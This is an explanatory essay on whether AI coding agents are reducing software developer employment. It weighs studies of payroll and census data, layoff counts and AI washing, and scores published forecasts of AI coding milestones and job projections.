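Malo and colleagues list, but do not estimate, the costs that a customer should compare when deciding whether to buy a product or build one. The costs of buying are the subscription, connecting the product to other systems, administration, and being tied to one supplier. The costs of building are the first version, checking it, moving the data across, hosting, maintenance, and the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do.

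Suppose the shop owner pays £40 a month for a loyalty-card service and £200 to set it up, or £1,640 over three years. To build her own, she might spend £100 on an AI agent, £250 worth of her time on testing, £100 on moving customer records and £10 a month on hosting. If she also spends an hour a month on upkeep, at £25 an hour, that adds £900. A 5% chance of a £2,000 failure adds £100. Building her own would cost £1,810 over the three years, so she should keep the subscription.

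A better coding agent that halved the cost of upkeep would save her £450 and make building cheaper than buying, whereas halving the cost of the first version would save her only £50 and leave buying cheaper. This is a reason to expect customers to build their own narrow tools, such as screen recorders and PDF editors, before anything that needs regular upkeep.

The number of lost subscriptions is only a rough guide to the number of lost jobs. A company with 20 developers and 10,000 subscribers has one developer for every 500 customers, so if 500 customers leave, it loses the income that paid one developer. But the product still needs about as much maintenance, and the company may cut its sales staff first. The 500 former customers now each maintain their own tool, and some may have to hire help.

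### Will users replace developers?

The strongest argument that developers will lose jobs is that even if people want far more software and humans still do part of the work, those humans will be lawyers, scientists and shop owners. They know what the software is for and often know how to check its results. Malo and colleagues describe a scientific team that directs agents to build a tool for its own calculations and tests it against known results. If agents later learn to turn ordinary requests into sound specifications, test their own work and keep programs running, anyone who can use a computer could have agents build a tool for their own use.

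Narayanan and Kapoor would not expect this, for the same reason they don't expect vibe coders to replace engineers, which is that someone still has to make sound technical decisions and answer for them. That argument is weaker for a tool with one user, because she will notice its mistakes quickly and they harm only her.

The jobs formula can include this possibility. Let *d* be the share of the remaining human work that professional developers do. Their jobs then equal *d* × *h* × (*h* + *c*)^(−*e*). With *c* = 0.1 and an elasticity of 2, human work at *h* = 0.1 is 2.5 times its old level, so developers keep as many jobs as before only if they do at least 40% of it. At *h* = 0.5, they need to do at least 72%. If users did most of the work, the occupation could shrink even if demand for software was elastic and software became far cheaper and more plentiful.

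It is hard to tell whether *d* is falling, partly because people disagree about who counts as a developer. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the distinction may be semantic, since people will spend more time getting computers to do new things whatever their job is called. A warehouse manager who spends two days a week directing agents to build stock-tracking tools does work a developer might once have done, but she will still appear in official statistics as a warehouse manager.

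## Reading employment figures and layoff announcements

The effect of AI on the number of programming jobs depends on things that are hard to measure, such as how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Employment records show how the number of jobs changed, but not why. Any drop in programming jobs since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 has at least four possible explanations. AI may have reduced the need for programmers, but software companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, when people spent more money online, and may have been cutting back. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and a change in tax law that year made software development more expensive.

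Researchers estimate counterfactual employment, the number of people who would work as programmers without AI, by looking for patterns that an ordinary slump would not produce.

| Comparison | In an ordinary slump | If AI is displacing developers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and other staff in the same industry | Both shrink by about the same proportion | Developers become a smaller share of the staff |
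| Jobs in which people hand tasks to AI and jobs in which they work alongside it | No particular difference | The first group does worse |
| Hiring before and after business conditions improve | Hiring recovers | Hiring stays low |
| Firms that use AI heavily and similar firms that don't | Similar changes in staff | Heavy users employ fewer developers |

None of these comparisons is conclusive by itself. For example, a struggling company may lay off its developers first because it can postpone new features, and companies that adopt AI early often differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

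### Which programmers a figure counts

In March 2025 the Washington Post reported that more than a quarter of American computer-programming jobs had disappeared in two years. The figure covered only computer programmers, a small occupation counted separately from software developers. The Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto calculate that in 2022 programmers made up about 0.3% of employed Americans and software developers about 1.4%, so a rise of just over 5% in the number of developers would make up for the loss of a quarter of the programmers. Some of the lost jobs may also have changed category. In the government's household survey, analysts assign occupations based on how people describe their work, so a programmer who starts calling herself a developer may be counted as one.

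Counts of the same occupation can also disagree. ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. In the household survey, the number of people in coding jobs grew by nearly 5% a year for most of that period. The two sources define the group differently, and ADP counts only workers on its clients' payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) show how much the choice of firms can matter. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in their ADP data fell by 3.7% if they let firms enter and leave the sample, and rose by 6.3% if they followed the same firms throughout. The official total rose by 3.1%.

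### Comparing coders with their colleagues

Crane and Soto's March 2026 study is probably the best attempt to separate a slump in the software industry from a shock to coders. They used a US government database that rates the importance of programming to each occupation from 1 to 5, and counted an occupation as coding if it scored at least about 2.8. This included programmers, database administrators and some scientists and statisticians, but excluded managers of computer departments. The group made up 3.7% of all employment, or about 5.8 million people.

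The database has no programming score for software developers, the largest occupation in the group. A statistical estimate from its list of their tasks, which hardly mentions coding, gave them only 2.3. Crane and Soto instead gave them a 4, because many developers in a census survey described their work with phrases like "write code".

The number of coders has grown by about 1% a year since ChatGPT's release, down from about 4.9% a year before it.

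Crane and Soto wanted to find out how much of the slowdown came from the industries that employ coders. They estimated how many coders there would be if their number had grown as fast as that of other staff in the same industries. Suppose there are 100 coders, 60 in software companies and 40 in banks. In one year, the number of other staff grows by 1% in software companies and 3% in banks. At those rates, the number of coders would have grown by 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.8%. If there are 99 coders at the end of the year, their number has fallen by 1%, which leaves a gap of 2.8 percentage points. High interest rates or a fall in orders would normally hold back coders and their colleagues alike, so a gap suggests that something happened to coding in particular.

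Crane and Soto found that coders were falling behind their colleagues by about one point a year before November 2022, and have fallen behind by about four points a year since then. They estimate the shock to coders as the difference, 3.2 points. They ran the same calculation for the fifth of jobs in which people use AI least and found no clear change.

They found that coders' employment growth slowed by 3.9 points a year across the economy, and that conditions in the industries employing coders explain about 0.7 points of that. In industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, such as software publishing, growth slowed by 6.2 points, and industry conditions explain over 40% of that. Both the software slump and something specific to coders therefore contributed to the slowdown.

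### What 500,000 missing jobs means

Crane and Soto illustrate the size of their estimate by applying it to 5.8 million coding jobs. If that number shrinks by 3% a year for three years, relative to what would have happened otherwise, about 5.3 million are left, so there would be roughly 500,000 more coding jobs without large-scale use of AI. They warn that this doesn't mean AI eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy. Many people who would have become coders found other work, and some may use their coding skills in management or other jobs that the survey doesn't count as coding.

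One of Crane and Soto's tests of their method on earlier technologies shows another problem with the estimate. The number of American bank tellers stayed about the same from 1980, while the rest of the banking workforce grew. The method correctly shows a large shock to tellers, whose work cash machines had partly taken over. But cash machines also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and hired more staff, including tellers. The counterfactual includes that growth, even though cash machines helped to cause it. In the same way, if AI helps software companies expand, the shortfall of coders will overstate the number of jobs they have lost to AI, and if AI causes software companies to shrink, the shortfall will understate it.

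The estimate also depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, coders still usually fell behind, but in about half of the tests the result was too weak to distinguish from chance.

The timing also complicates the case that AI caused the shortfall. The gap between coders and their colleagues did not widen much until the middle of 2024. Some delay makes sense, since few managers would have changed their hiring plans as soon as ChatGPT came out. But in 2024 most developers were still using autocomplete tools and chatbots, which Chen and Stratton found barely raised firms' output. Tools that saved so little labour are unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. Crane and Soto point out that a company that expects AI to replace some coders soon may stop hiring before it has gained any productivity. That would explain the timing, but part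 of the shortfall would then reflect what managers believed about AI, and they may reverse it if they were wrong.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues have better data on individual workers, though not on the whole country. They use the payroll records of firms that were ADP clients in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees at a time. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do. Software developers and customer service staff are in the most exposed group.

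Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Older workers have no comparable gap, and the number of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

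In October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that since ChatGPT's release, employment had fallen sharply among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups, and grown among older developers. If AI were already doing developers' whole job, experienced developers would probably be losing work too. The growth among older developers fits better with AI taking over the kinds of tasks companies used to give beginners.

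Employment among young workers fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, not in those where they mostly work through a task with it. This is one of the stronger reasons to suspect AI as a cause, because it isn't obvious why rising interest rates would affect the first group of occupations more.

Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs has continued to fall, though perhaps more slowly. It was 4.3% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, according to ADP Research, and 3% lower in July, according to Richardson in *Canaries Dashboard*. July was the 34th month in a row with a year-on-year fall.

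### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that the divergence began before ChatGPT. Jobs exposed to AI, many of them office jobs, boomed early in the pandemic and then lost ground. Among workers aged 22 to 25, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that the most exposed fifth of jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, and has since lost about 30. So about 13 of the 30 points only undo the pandemic boom. The researchers reply that the exposed jobs were back at their old relative position by November 2022, and that the other 17 points came later. That answers the claim that the whole decline is a return to normal, but it doesn't show what caused the later decline. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab itself thinks that other causes probably explain the declines before 2024.

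Pandemic over-hiring is a better-supported explanation for the slump in software companies. Crane and Soto found that employment in industries with many coders is now almost exactly where it would be if its pre-pandemic growth had continued. Employment in these industries grew by 3.8% a year from 2016 to 2019, grew faster still until late 2022, and then fell by 1% a year. A reader who sees only the recent decline could mistake a return to trend for the start of a collapse. Over-hiring less easily explains why coders fell behind other staff in the same industries, unless companies had over-hired coders in particular.

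Interest rates seem to matter less. The jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI, and the gap for young workers kept widening after rates began to fall. But the available measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected technology firms that relied on cheap financing.

The table shows how far young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell behind those in the least exposed fifth, after Brynjolfsson and his colleagues allowed for each explanation.

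| Explanation allowed for | Gap, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three together | 8 points, too uncertain to rule out zero |

Allowing for education makes the most difference. Exposed jobs usually require a degree, so anything that has hurt recent graduates, such as the disruption of universities during the pandemic, would look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues answer that AI itself may be hurting graduates, because language models are good at the written, standardised knowledge that degrees teach. If so, allowing for education removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. They sensibly treat the two figures as a range. AI exposure goes with a gap of between 9 and 18 points, and nobody yet knows how much of it AI caused.

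The tax change is harder to dismiss as an explanation for developers than for young office workers in general. From 2022, American companies had to deduct research costs, including developers' salaries, over several years instead of at once, which made developers more expensive to employ. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that their result hardly changes when they leave out computer occupations, so the pattern is wider than software, but the tax rule could still have caused the decline among developers. Crane and Soto offer better evidence against the tax explanation. They found that coders also fell behind by about three points a year in industries with few coders, where the rule probably mattered less. The shortfall among young workers also grew in the year after Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025.

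The payroll records may also exaggerate the gap. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only about 2 points in the Census Bureau's large annual survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources differ mostly in education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where most developers work, the gaps are similar, at 23 and 21 points. So the national figures are a reason to doubt that there is a general crisis for young workers, but a much weaker reason to doubt that there is one in software and similar industries.

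Studies that compare firms give conflicting answers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises several:

- Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. The adopters also removed tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for junior jobs.
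- Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that encouraged the use of AI.
- Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for the fall in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues followed their method as closely as they could on payroll data and still found a link with AI.

The Danish result is the hardest to reconcile with AI as the cause. Firms that encourage AI may not use it much, and people at other firms may use it every day, so the comparison could miss a real effect. But if AI were already replacing beginners on a large scale, one would expect at least some difference between the two kinds of firm. For software, however, Raymond and Dillon found that early adopters of Copilot hired fewer technical staff, which suggests that AI did play a part. AI has probably contributed to the fall in entry-level hiring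 of developers, but nobody has measured well by how much.

### Why hiring falls before anyone loses a job

Suppose a company employs 40 developers aged 22 to 25. Each year it hires ten 22-year-olds, ten of its developers turn 26, and nobody leaves. If it starts hiring only five a year, it will have 35 developers in that age group after one year and 20 after four, halving the group without dismissing anyone. The number of older developers will keep rising for a while, because earlier hires are still turning 26.

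Payroll records show that both hiring and departures have fallen across the economy since 2022. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised them. The employment gap between the two groups opened because hiring fell more in the most exposed jobs. But Brynjolfsson and his colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs, so dismissals may be starting to play a part.

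Leaving a post empty is cheaper than dismissing someone and easier to reverse. The company pays no severance, keeps the people who know its software, and can advertise the job next year if the AI doesn't work well. New graduates depend most on new vacancies, so their employment is a good early signal. But it is a poor way to tell AI from a slump, since a company short of money also freezes hiring. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues checked whether a general hiring freeze might explain their result by looking at jobs that don't need a degree, where people start work younger, and found a similar gap there.

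A hiring freeze should show up in job postings sooner than in employment. Crane and Soto cite data from the job site Indeed showing that postings for software developers fell by more than half during 2022 and 2023, were mostly flat from 2024, and had risen slightly by early 2026. Most of the fall therefore happened before coders' employment began to lag far behind that of their colleagues, which suggests that the main cause was the end of the hiring boom. Postings have also become a less reliable sign of hiring. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton, which found that AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they are less intent on filling.

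### Counting announced layoffs

News reports about AI layoffs usually rely on figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new jobs. Each month it counts the job cuts that American employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. It has listed AI as a reason since 2023.

Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026 and attributed 20,992 of them to AI, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Cuts attributed to AI totaled 142,393 over the first eleven months of the year. That was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than a year earlier, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. These figures are easy to misread in several ways.

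AI's share of announced job cuts depends on a few large announcements. It rose from 7% in January to 25% in March and nearly 40% in May, according to Prokerala's *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (2026). By October it was below 3%, and in November it was 28%. AI's abilities didn't change that much from month to month, so the share reflects which companies happened to make an announcement more than what AI could do.

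Cuts attributed to AI rose while total cuts fell. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) puts all announced cuts for the first eleven months of 2026 at 41% below the year before, and unemployment in October at 4.1%. The drop looks larger because the 2025 total included mass layoffs from the federal government. In November 2025, companies attributed 20,217 cuts to "restructuring", the leading reason, and 6,280 to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). These categories overlap, so a company that would have said "restructuring" in 2025 may say "AI" in 2026 about the same kind of cut.

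Announcements also cover every occupation. In November the companies citing AI included technology firms, but also the consumer-goods maker Procter & Gamble, which plans to use automation to cut its supply-chain staff by 20–30% by 2030, and the insurer Allstate, which plans to reduce its workforce as part of an AI project. Neither plan is mainly about developers. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) advises caution with the count because it doesn't separate cuts happening soon from cuts planned for years ahead.

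The largest omission from layoff announcements is jobs that nobody fills. Since 2023, employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI across all occupations. Crane and Soto's rough estimate of missing jobs for coders alone is more than twice that number. If AI's main effect so far is on hiring, layoff announcements will leave out most of that effect, even if every company gives its reasons honestly.

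### What companies mean when they cite AI

AI washing means blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. Executives have an incentive to do this because investors are more likely to welcome a company that has found a cheaper way to work than one that overhired or lost customers. But a company that sincerely cites AI may not mean that AI now does the work of the people it dismissed. It may expect AI to do that work later, or it may need the money to pay for AI.

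Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, is the most discussed case. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, and said that AI tools now let a much smaller team do more. Its share price jumped. But Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019, so even after the cut it was about 50% larger than before the pandemic. Dorsey accepted that the company had hired too many people during the pandemic, but said it had corrected this in 2024. Without a record of who did what before and after the cut, outsiders can't tell how many of the roughly 4,000 jobs AI has taken over.

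Snap, which owns Snapchat, and the software company Atlassian also announced large job cuts in 2026 and cited AI. Atlassian's chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, said its cuts would help pay for more investment in AI. In that case people lose their jobs because of AI even though it does none of their work, and the company may still need someone to do that work.

Companies often appear to cut staff because of what they expect AI to do. In January 2026, Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan reported in Harvard Business Review that 21% of the executives they surveyed had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI already in use. The survey covers all kinds of work, and executives may not know exactly which kind of cut they made. Still, the difference is about tenfold, and it fits Crane and Soto's point that a company may cut staff before AI has made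 anyone more productive.

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers filing the legally required notice of a large layoff to tick a box if automation or new technology was a reason. By early 2026 no employer had ticked it, although some of those filing had talked publicly about replacing work with AI. Employers write press releases for investors, and ticking the box on a government form invites further questions. The empty boxes are therefore a good reason to doubt some of the press releases, but weak evidence that AI played no part. Employers who leave posts vacant because of AI don't have to file a notice at all.

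### Where AI has taken over the coding

The best records of AI taking over developers' work come from companies that were not shrinking. At the customer-support software company that He and colleagues studied, AI came to write most pull requests, yet the number of people opening them appears to have grown by about half, judging by how much faster total output rose than output per developer. StrongDM set up its software factory with a new team, so the AI had no earlier developers to displace. These cases show that AI can take over most of the coding without a company cutting its staff. But both companies were trying to build more software, and a company that already has all the software it needs might cut staff instead.

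A company's explanation for a layoff could be checked if it kept records of its orders and of the hours each feature takes. Suppose a firm that builds software for hospitals goes from 400 developers to 280 and says that AI is the reason. According to its order book, customers want 10% fewer features than last year, so without AI it would have needed 360 developers. According to its logs, each feature takes 12.5% fewer hours than before, as in the refund example, so it now needs 315. AI already in use therefore accounts for 45 of the 120 lost jobs, and the fall in orders for 40. The firm may have cut the other 35 because it expects AI to improve, because it had hired too many people earlier, or because it plans to have the remaining developers work longer hours. If it starts hiring again within a year, it probably expected too much from AI.

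### Questions to ask

For an employment figure:

- Does it include programmers, developers or both?
- What is the starting date? If a firm had 100 developers in 2019, 140 in 2022 and 125 in 2026, its staff has fallen by 11% since 2022 and risen by 25% since 2019.
- Did colleagues in the same industry do better? If everyone's jobs declined together, AI coding tools are an unlikely cause.
- Does it count people employed, people hired, vacancies or layoffs? Hiring can halve while the other figures barely move.
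- Does the source cover the whole country, or only one company's clients or users?

For a layoff announcement:

- Which tasks does AI now do that the dismissed people did? Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-data firm Lightcast both say that a layoff plan should name the work AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).
- Is the AI in use already, or does the company expect to use it?
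- How many people did the company employ in 2019, and how have its sales changed since?
- Who does the work now? It may have gone to the remaining staff, to contractors or to an office in another country.
- How many of the dismissed people were developers?
- Did the company give the same reason on any form that it had to file by law?

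## Making a forecast and checking it

A company that lays off developers because it expects AI to improve is acting on a forecast, and so is a student who decides against a computing degree. Published forecasts are hard for either to use because forecasters who seem to contradict each other are often predicting different events, and some give no date.

### What each forecaster predicts

Dario Amodei's predictions are about how much work AI will do. In March 2025, he said AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve, according to ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*. At Davos in January 2026, he said AI might be handling most of a software engineer's work in six to twelve months (Fortune, 2026).

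The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones at the leading AI company. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives dates for the automated coder, an AI the company would rather keep than its human engineers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) covers a later milestone, an AI worth more to the company than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

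The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects the number of jobs over the decade to 2035 in its *Employment Projections* (2026), and WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook* quotes the bureau's figure for developers.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Reasoning | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code, then essentially all of it | September 2025, then March 2026 | Fast progress in coding models | Missed for the industry; close to true, but late, at some companies |
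| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most of a software engineer's work | July 2026 to January 2027 | Some Anthropic engineers already only edit what AI writes | Almost due |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated coder | Three forecasters' medians: November 2027, January 2029, January 2030 | Trends in engineers' speed, task length and AI companies' revenue | Not due |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that could replace an AI company's researchers | Probably 2027 | METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic | Not due |
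| Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize, May 2025 | Technology companies need nobody with software expertise | None, but probably after much other white-collar work | Some tasks are easy to train AI on; the last ones need an AI that can do almost any computer job | Coding has gone first; people still do much of the rest |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, June 2026 | AI does not replace software engineers, and demand for them may grow | None | People have to decide what to build and answer for it | Consistent so far |
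| Bureau of Labor Statistics, August 2026 | 10.2% more US software developers | 2035 | Past trends, with cautious adjustments for AI | Not due |

Amodei and the AI Futures Project could be right about everything in the table even if the number of developers grows, because none of their forecasts is about the number of jobs.

Mechanize disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the same event, but both sides expect much the same thing for the next few years. Erdil and colleagues think developers will spend more time defining what an application should do, planning features, testing and coordinating teams. Narayanan and Kapoor describe roughly the same role for people. Neither side names a date, so it is hard to say what could happen before 2030 that would prove either wrong.

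*We are all Product Engineers now (2026)*, a ten-year forecast on the blog Seldo.com, starts from an assumption close to Mechanize's but reaches an optimistic conclusion. Its author assumes that agents will take over review, testing, release and monitoring as well as coding, and that demand for software has no upper limit. The author's evidence of unmet demand is that dentists, schools and government departments have terrible websites because nobody can afford better ones. People's remaining work would be to find out what users want. The author admits that readers who reject the assumption about demand will probably think the profession is doomed. Even if both assumptions hold, the people doing the remaining work may not need software skills, in which case agents would have replaced developers by this reference's definition.

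### Scoring Amodei's predictions

The first deadline for Amodei's prediction passed in September 2025, when AI was far from writing 90% of the world's code. The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research interpreted the prediction more generously, as being about Anthropic's own code, but still doubted that Amodei was right.

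Some companies reached the forecast level later. Boris Cherny said in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, although the company's count for May was a little over 80%. At the customer-support software company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, seven months after the deadline. Developers across the industry told JetBrains in mid-2026 that agents had written about 47% of their code.

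Amodei's prediction was about code, but many people took it as a prediction about jobs, and that prediction has been much less accurate. The customer-support company seems to have had about 50% more developers by the time AI was writing nearly all its pull requests. The number of American coders is still growing, though Crane and Soto estimate that it grows about three percentage points a year more slowly than it otherwise would. Erdil and colleagues predicted this combination in May 2025, writing that AI would soon produce the vast majority of code but that most engineering jobs would not immediately disappear.

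The Davos prediction, which ends in January 2027, is harder to check because "most" of an engineer's work could mean most of the tasks, the hours or the value. Hours are probably the fairest measure. If AI does most of the work, developers should spend less than half as long on each finished change as before. At He and colleagues' company, developer time per pull request had fallen by between a third and a half by April 2026, and the researchers consider that company close to an ideal case. Models have improved since then, so the keenest adopters may have more than halved that time by January, but most companies probably won't have.

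### Why the milestone dates keep moving

In August 2026, the three AI Futures Project forecasters each gave a range of dates for the arrival of the automated coder. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that it will arrive by their earliest date and a 90% chance by their latest.

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% (median) | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
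| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

News reports usually quote the medians, which are only about two years apart. The latest dates are 40 years apart, so the forecasters disagree much more about what happens if progress is slow.

Lifland and colleagues explain their simplest method in enough detail to reproduce. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up coding at the leading companies, and they assume that uplift minus one (the gain over working without AI) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

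The answer depends heavily on numbers that people dispute:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, the top of the range from METR's second trial | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months, from surveys of Anthropic's staff | November 2027 |
| 4, what Anthropic's staff reported in April | 5 months | September 2027 |

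People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, and Anthropic's staff may well exaggerate. But if they always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, their surveys still give the right doubling time. The method also gives predictions that people can check soon. On Kokotajlo's numbers, uplift should reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November.

His own median is earlier than May 2028 because the group's full model lets uplift grow faster as AI takes over more of the coding. Extrapolating uplift, task length and revenue separately gave him nearly the same date, which struck him and made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because one person chose the inputs for all three methods. The AI Futures Project says its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while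 choosing inputs.

Kokotajlo's median also became about two years earlier over eight months. It was late 2029 at the end of 2025, mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's first update of 2026, and November 2027 by August 2026.

The group checks its work more openly than most forecasters do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario the group published in 2025. In February they found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the group's estimate was 70–90%. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. Even their most aggressive August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

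When something happens that a model predicted was very unlikely, either the model or the measurement is wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blamed the model, and all of them now think that AI able to replace a company's researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's estimate influenced them most, so METR's next assessment of an AI company will be an important check on their forecasts. Outsiders can't easily check the current assessment because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

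All these dates assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The dates would be too early if a government or an industry chose to slow down, even if the group's technical judgement was perfect.

### The official projection

The Bureau of Labor Statistics updates its ten-year projections every year, and its expectations for software developers have fallen. The older figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) and O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. The employment levels in the last row follow from WageDex's figure of 174,700 extra jobs.

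| Decade | Developers at the start | Developers at the end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | 1,692,100 | 1,995,700 | 17.9% |
| 2024–34 | 1,693,800 | 1,961,400 | 16% |
| 2025–35 | about 1.71 million | about 1.89 million | 10.2% |

The bureau now expects fewer developers in 2035 than it once expected in 2033. Employment has also grown more slowly than the older projections implied. Steady growth towards 17.9% would have added just over 3% by 2025, but the table shows a rise of about 1%.

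Even the new figure is about three times the 3.5% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for all jobs. The bureau says its projections describe what would happen under specific assumptions and are not forecasts, so the figure is not an official prediction that AI won't harm developers. One of those assumptions is that technology and productivity will advance about as fast as they have in the past. If technology advances much faster, the bureau says, its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results.

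The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its projections for a new technology such as AI only where there is convincing evidence of a change, according to its factsheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. Computer jobs are one of the areas where it expects AI to matter most. The bureau projects 34.6% more data scientists, partly because companies will need them to develop and use AI, and 4.0% fewer office and administrative jobs, partly because of automation. It also assumes full employment in the final year, so its projections cannot show mass unemployment caused by AI.

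In August the bureau also began to rank occupations by their exposure to AI. TechInformed reports that web developers are among the 206 occupations in the top category, where AI can help with or do relatively many tasks. The ranking doesn't predict which jobs will disappear, and a highly exposed occupation can still grow, so a forecaster should consider exposure and expected job growth separately.

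### Choosing the event and its measure

A student who asks "Will AI replace programmers within ten years?" needs to choose an event to forecast before she can get a useful answer. She might choose whether the United States will employ fewer software developers in 2036 than in 2026, by the bureau's count. She has to name the source because counts differ. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Crane and Soto's method can't capture self-employment, so a developer who leaves a bank to start her own business may look like a lost job.

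When defining the event, the forecaster should also specify whether its cause matters. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, laid off staff after people began to ask chatbots instead. Those employees lost their jobs because AI removed the demand for their product, not because it did their work. These layoffs belong in a forecast of employment but not in a forecast of whole-job automation.

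Predictions about AI's abilities need a reliability level too. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some software tasks that take people years or even decades, but will reach 90% reliability only on tasks that take hours or days. Both figures are for the same systems and the same kind of task, which is easy to check and requires few new ideas. An employer who sees only the 50% figure will greatly overestimate what AI can do reliably.

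### From capability to adoption to jobs

AI has to be able to do the whole job before companies can let it, and companies have to let it before it can empty the occupation. A forecaster can put a probability on each of these steps, given that the one before has happened. The numbers here are only for illustration:

- There is a 50% chance that by 2036 AI can do a developer's whole job in ordinary companies.
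- If it can, there is a 40% chance that companies employing most developers let it do so.
- If they do, there is a 50% chance that employment collapses. It might not, because banks and other cautious employers could hire many of the developers who lose their jobs elsewhere.

Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%.

Someone who agrees with the AI Futures Project might raise the first probability to 95%, giving a result of 19%. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that companies will keep people answerable might cut the second from 40% to 5%, giving about 1%. With these numbers, the forecast depends more on whether companies will trust AI than on when it will be good enough.

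History supports a much lower starting estimate. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, automation has eliminated only one of the 270 jobs in the 1950 US census, the elevator operator. But none of the machines behind that record could write a program and decide what it should do, so the record should set only the starting estimate, which other evidence may justify raising.

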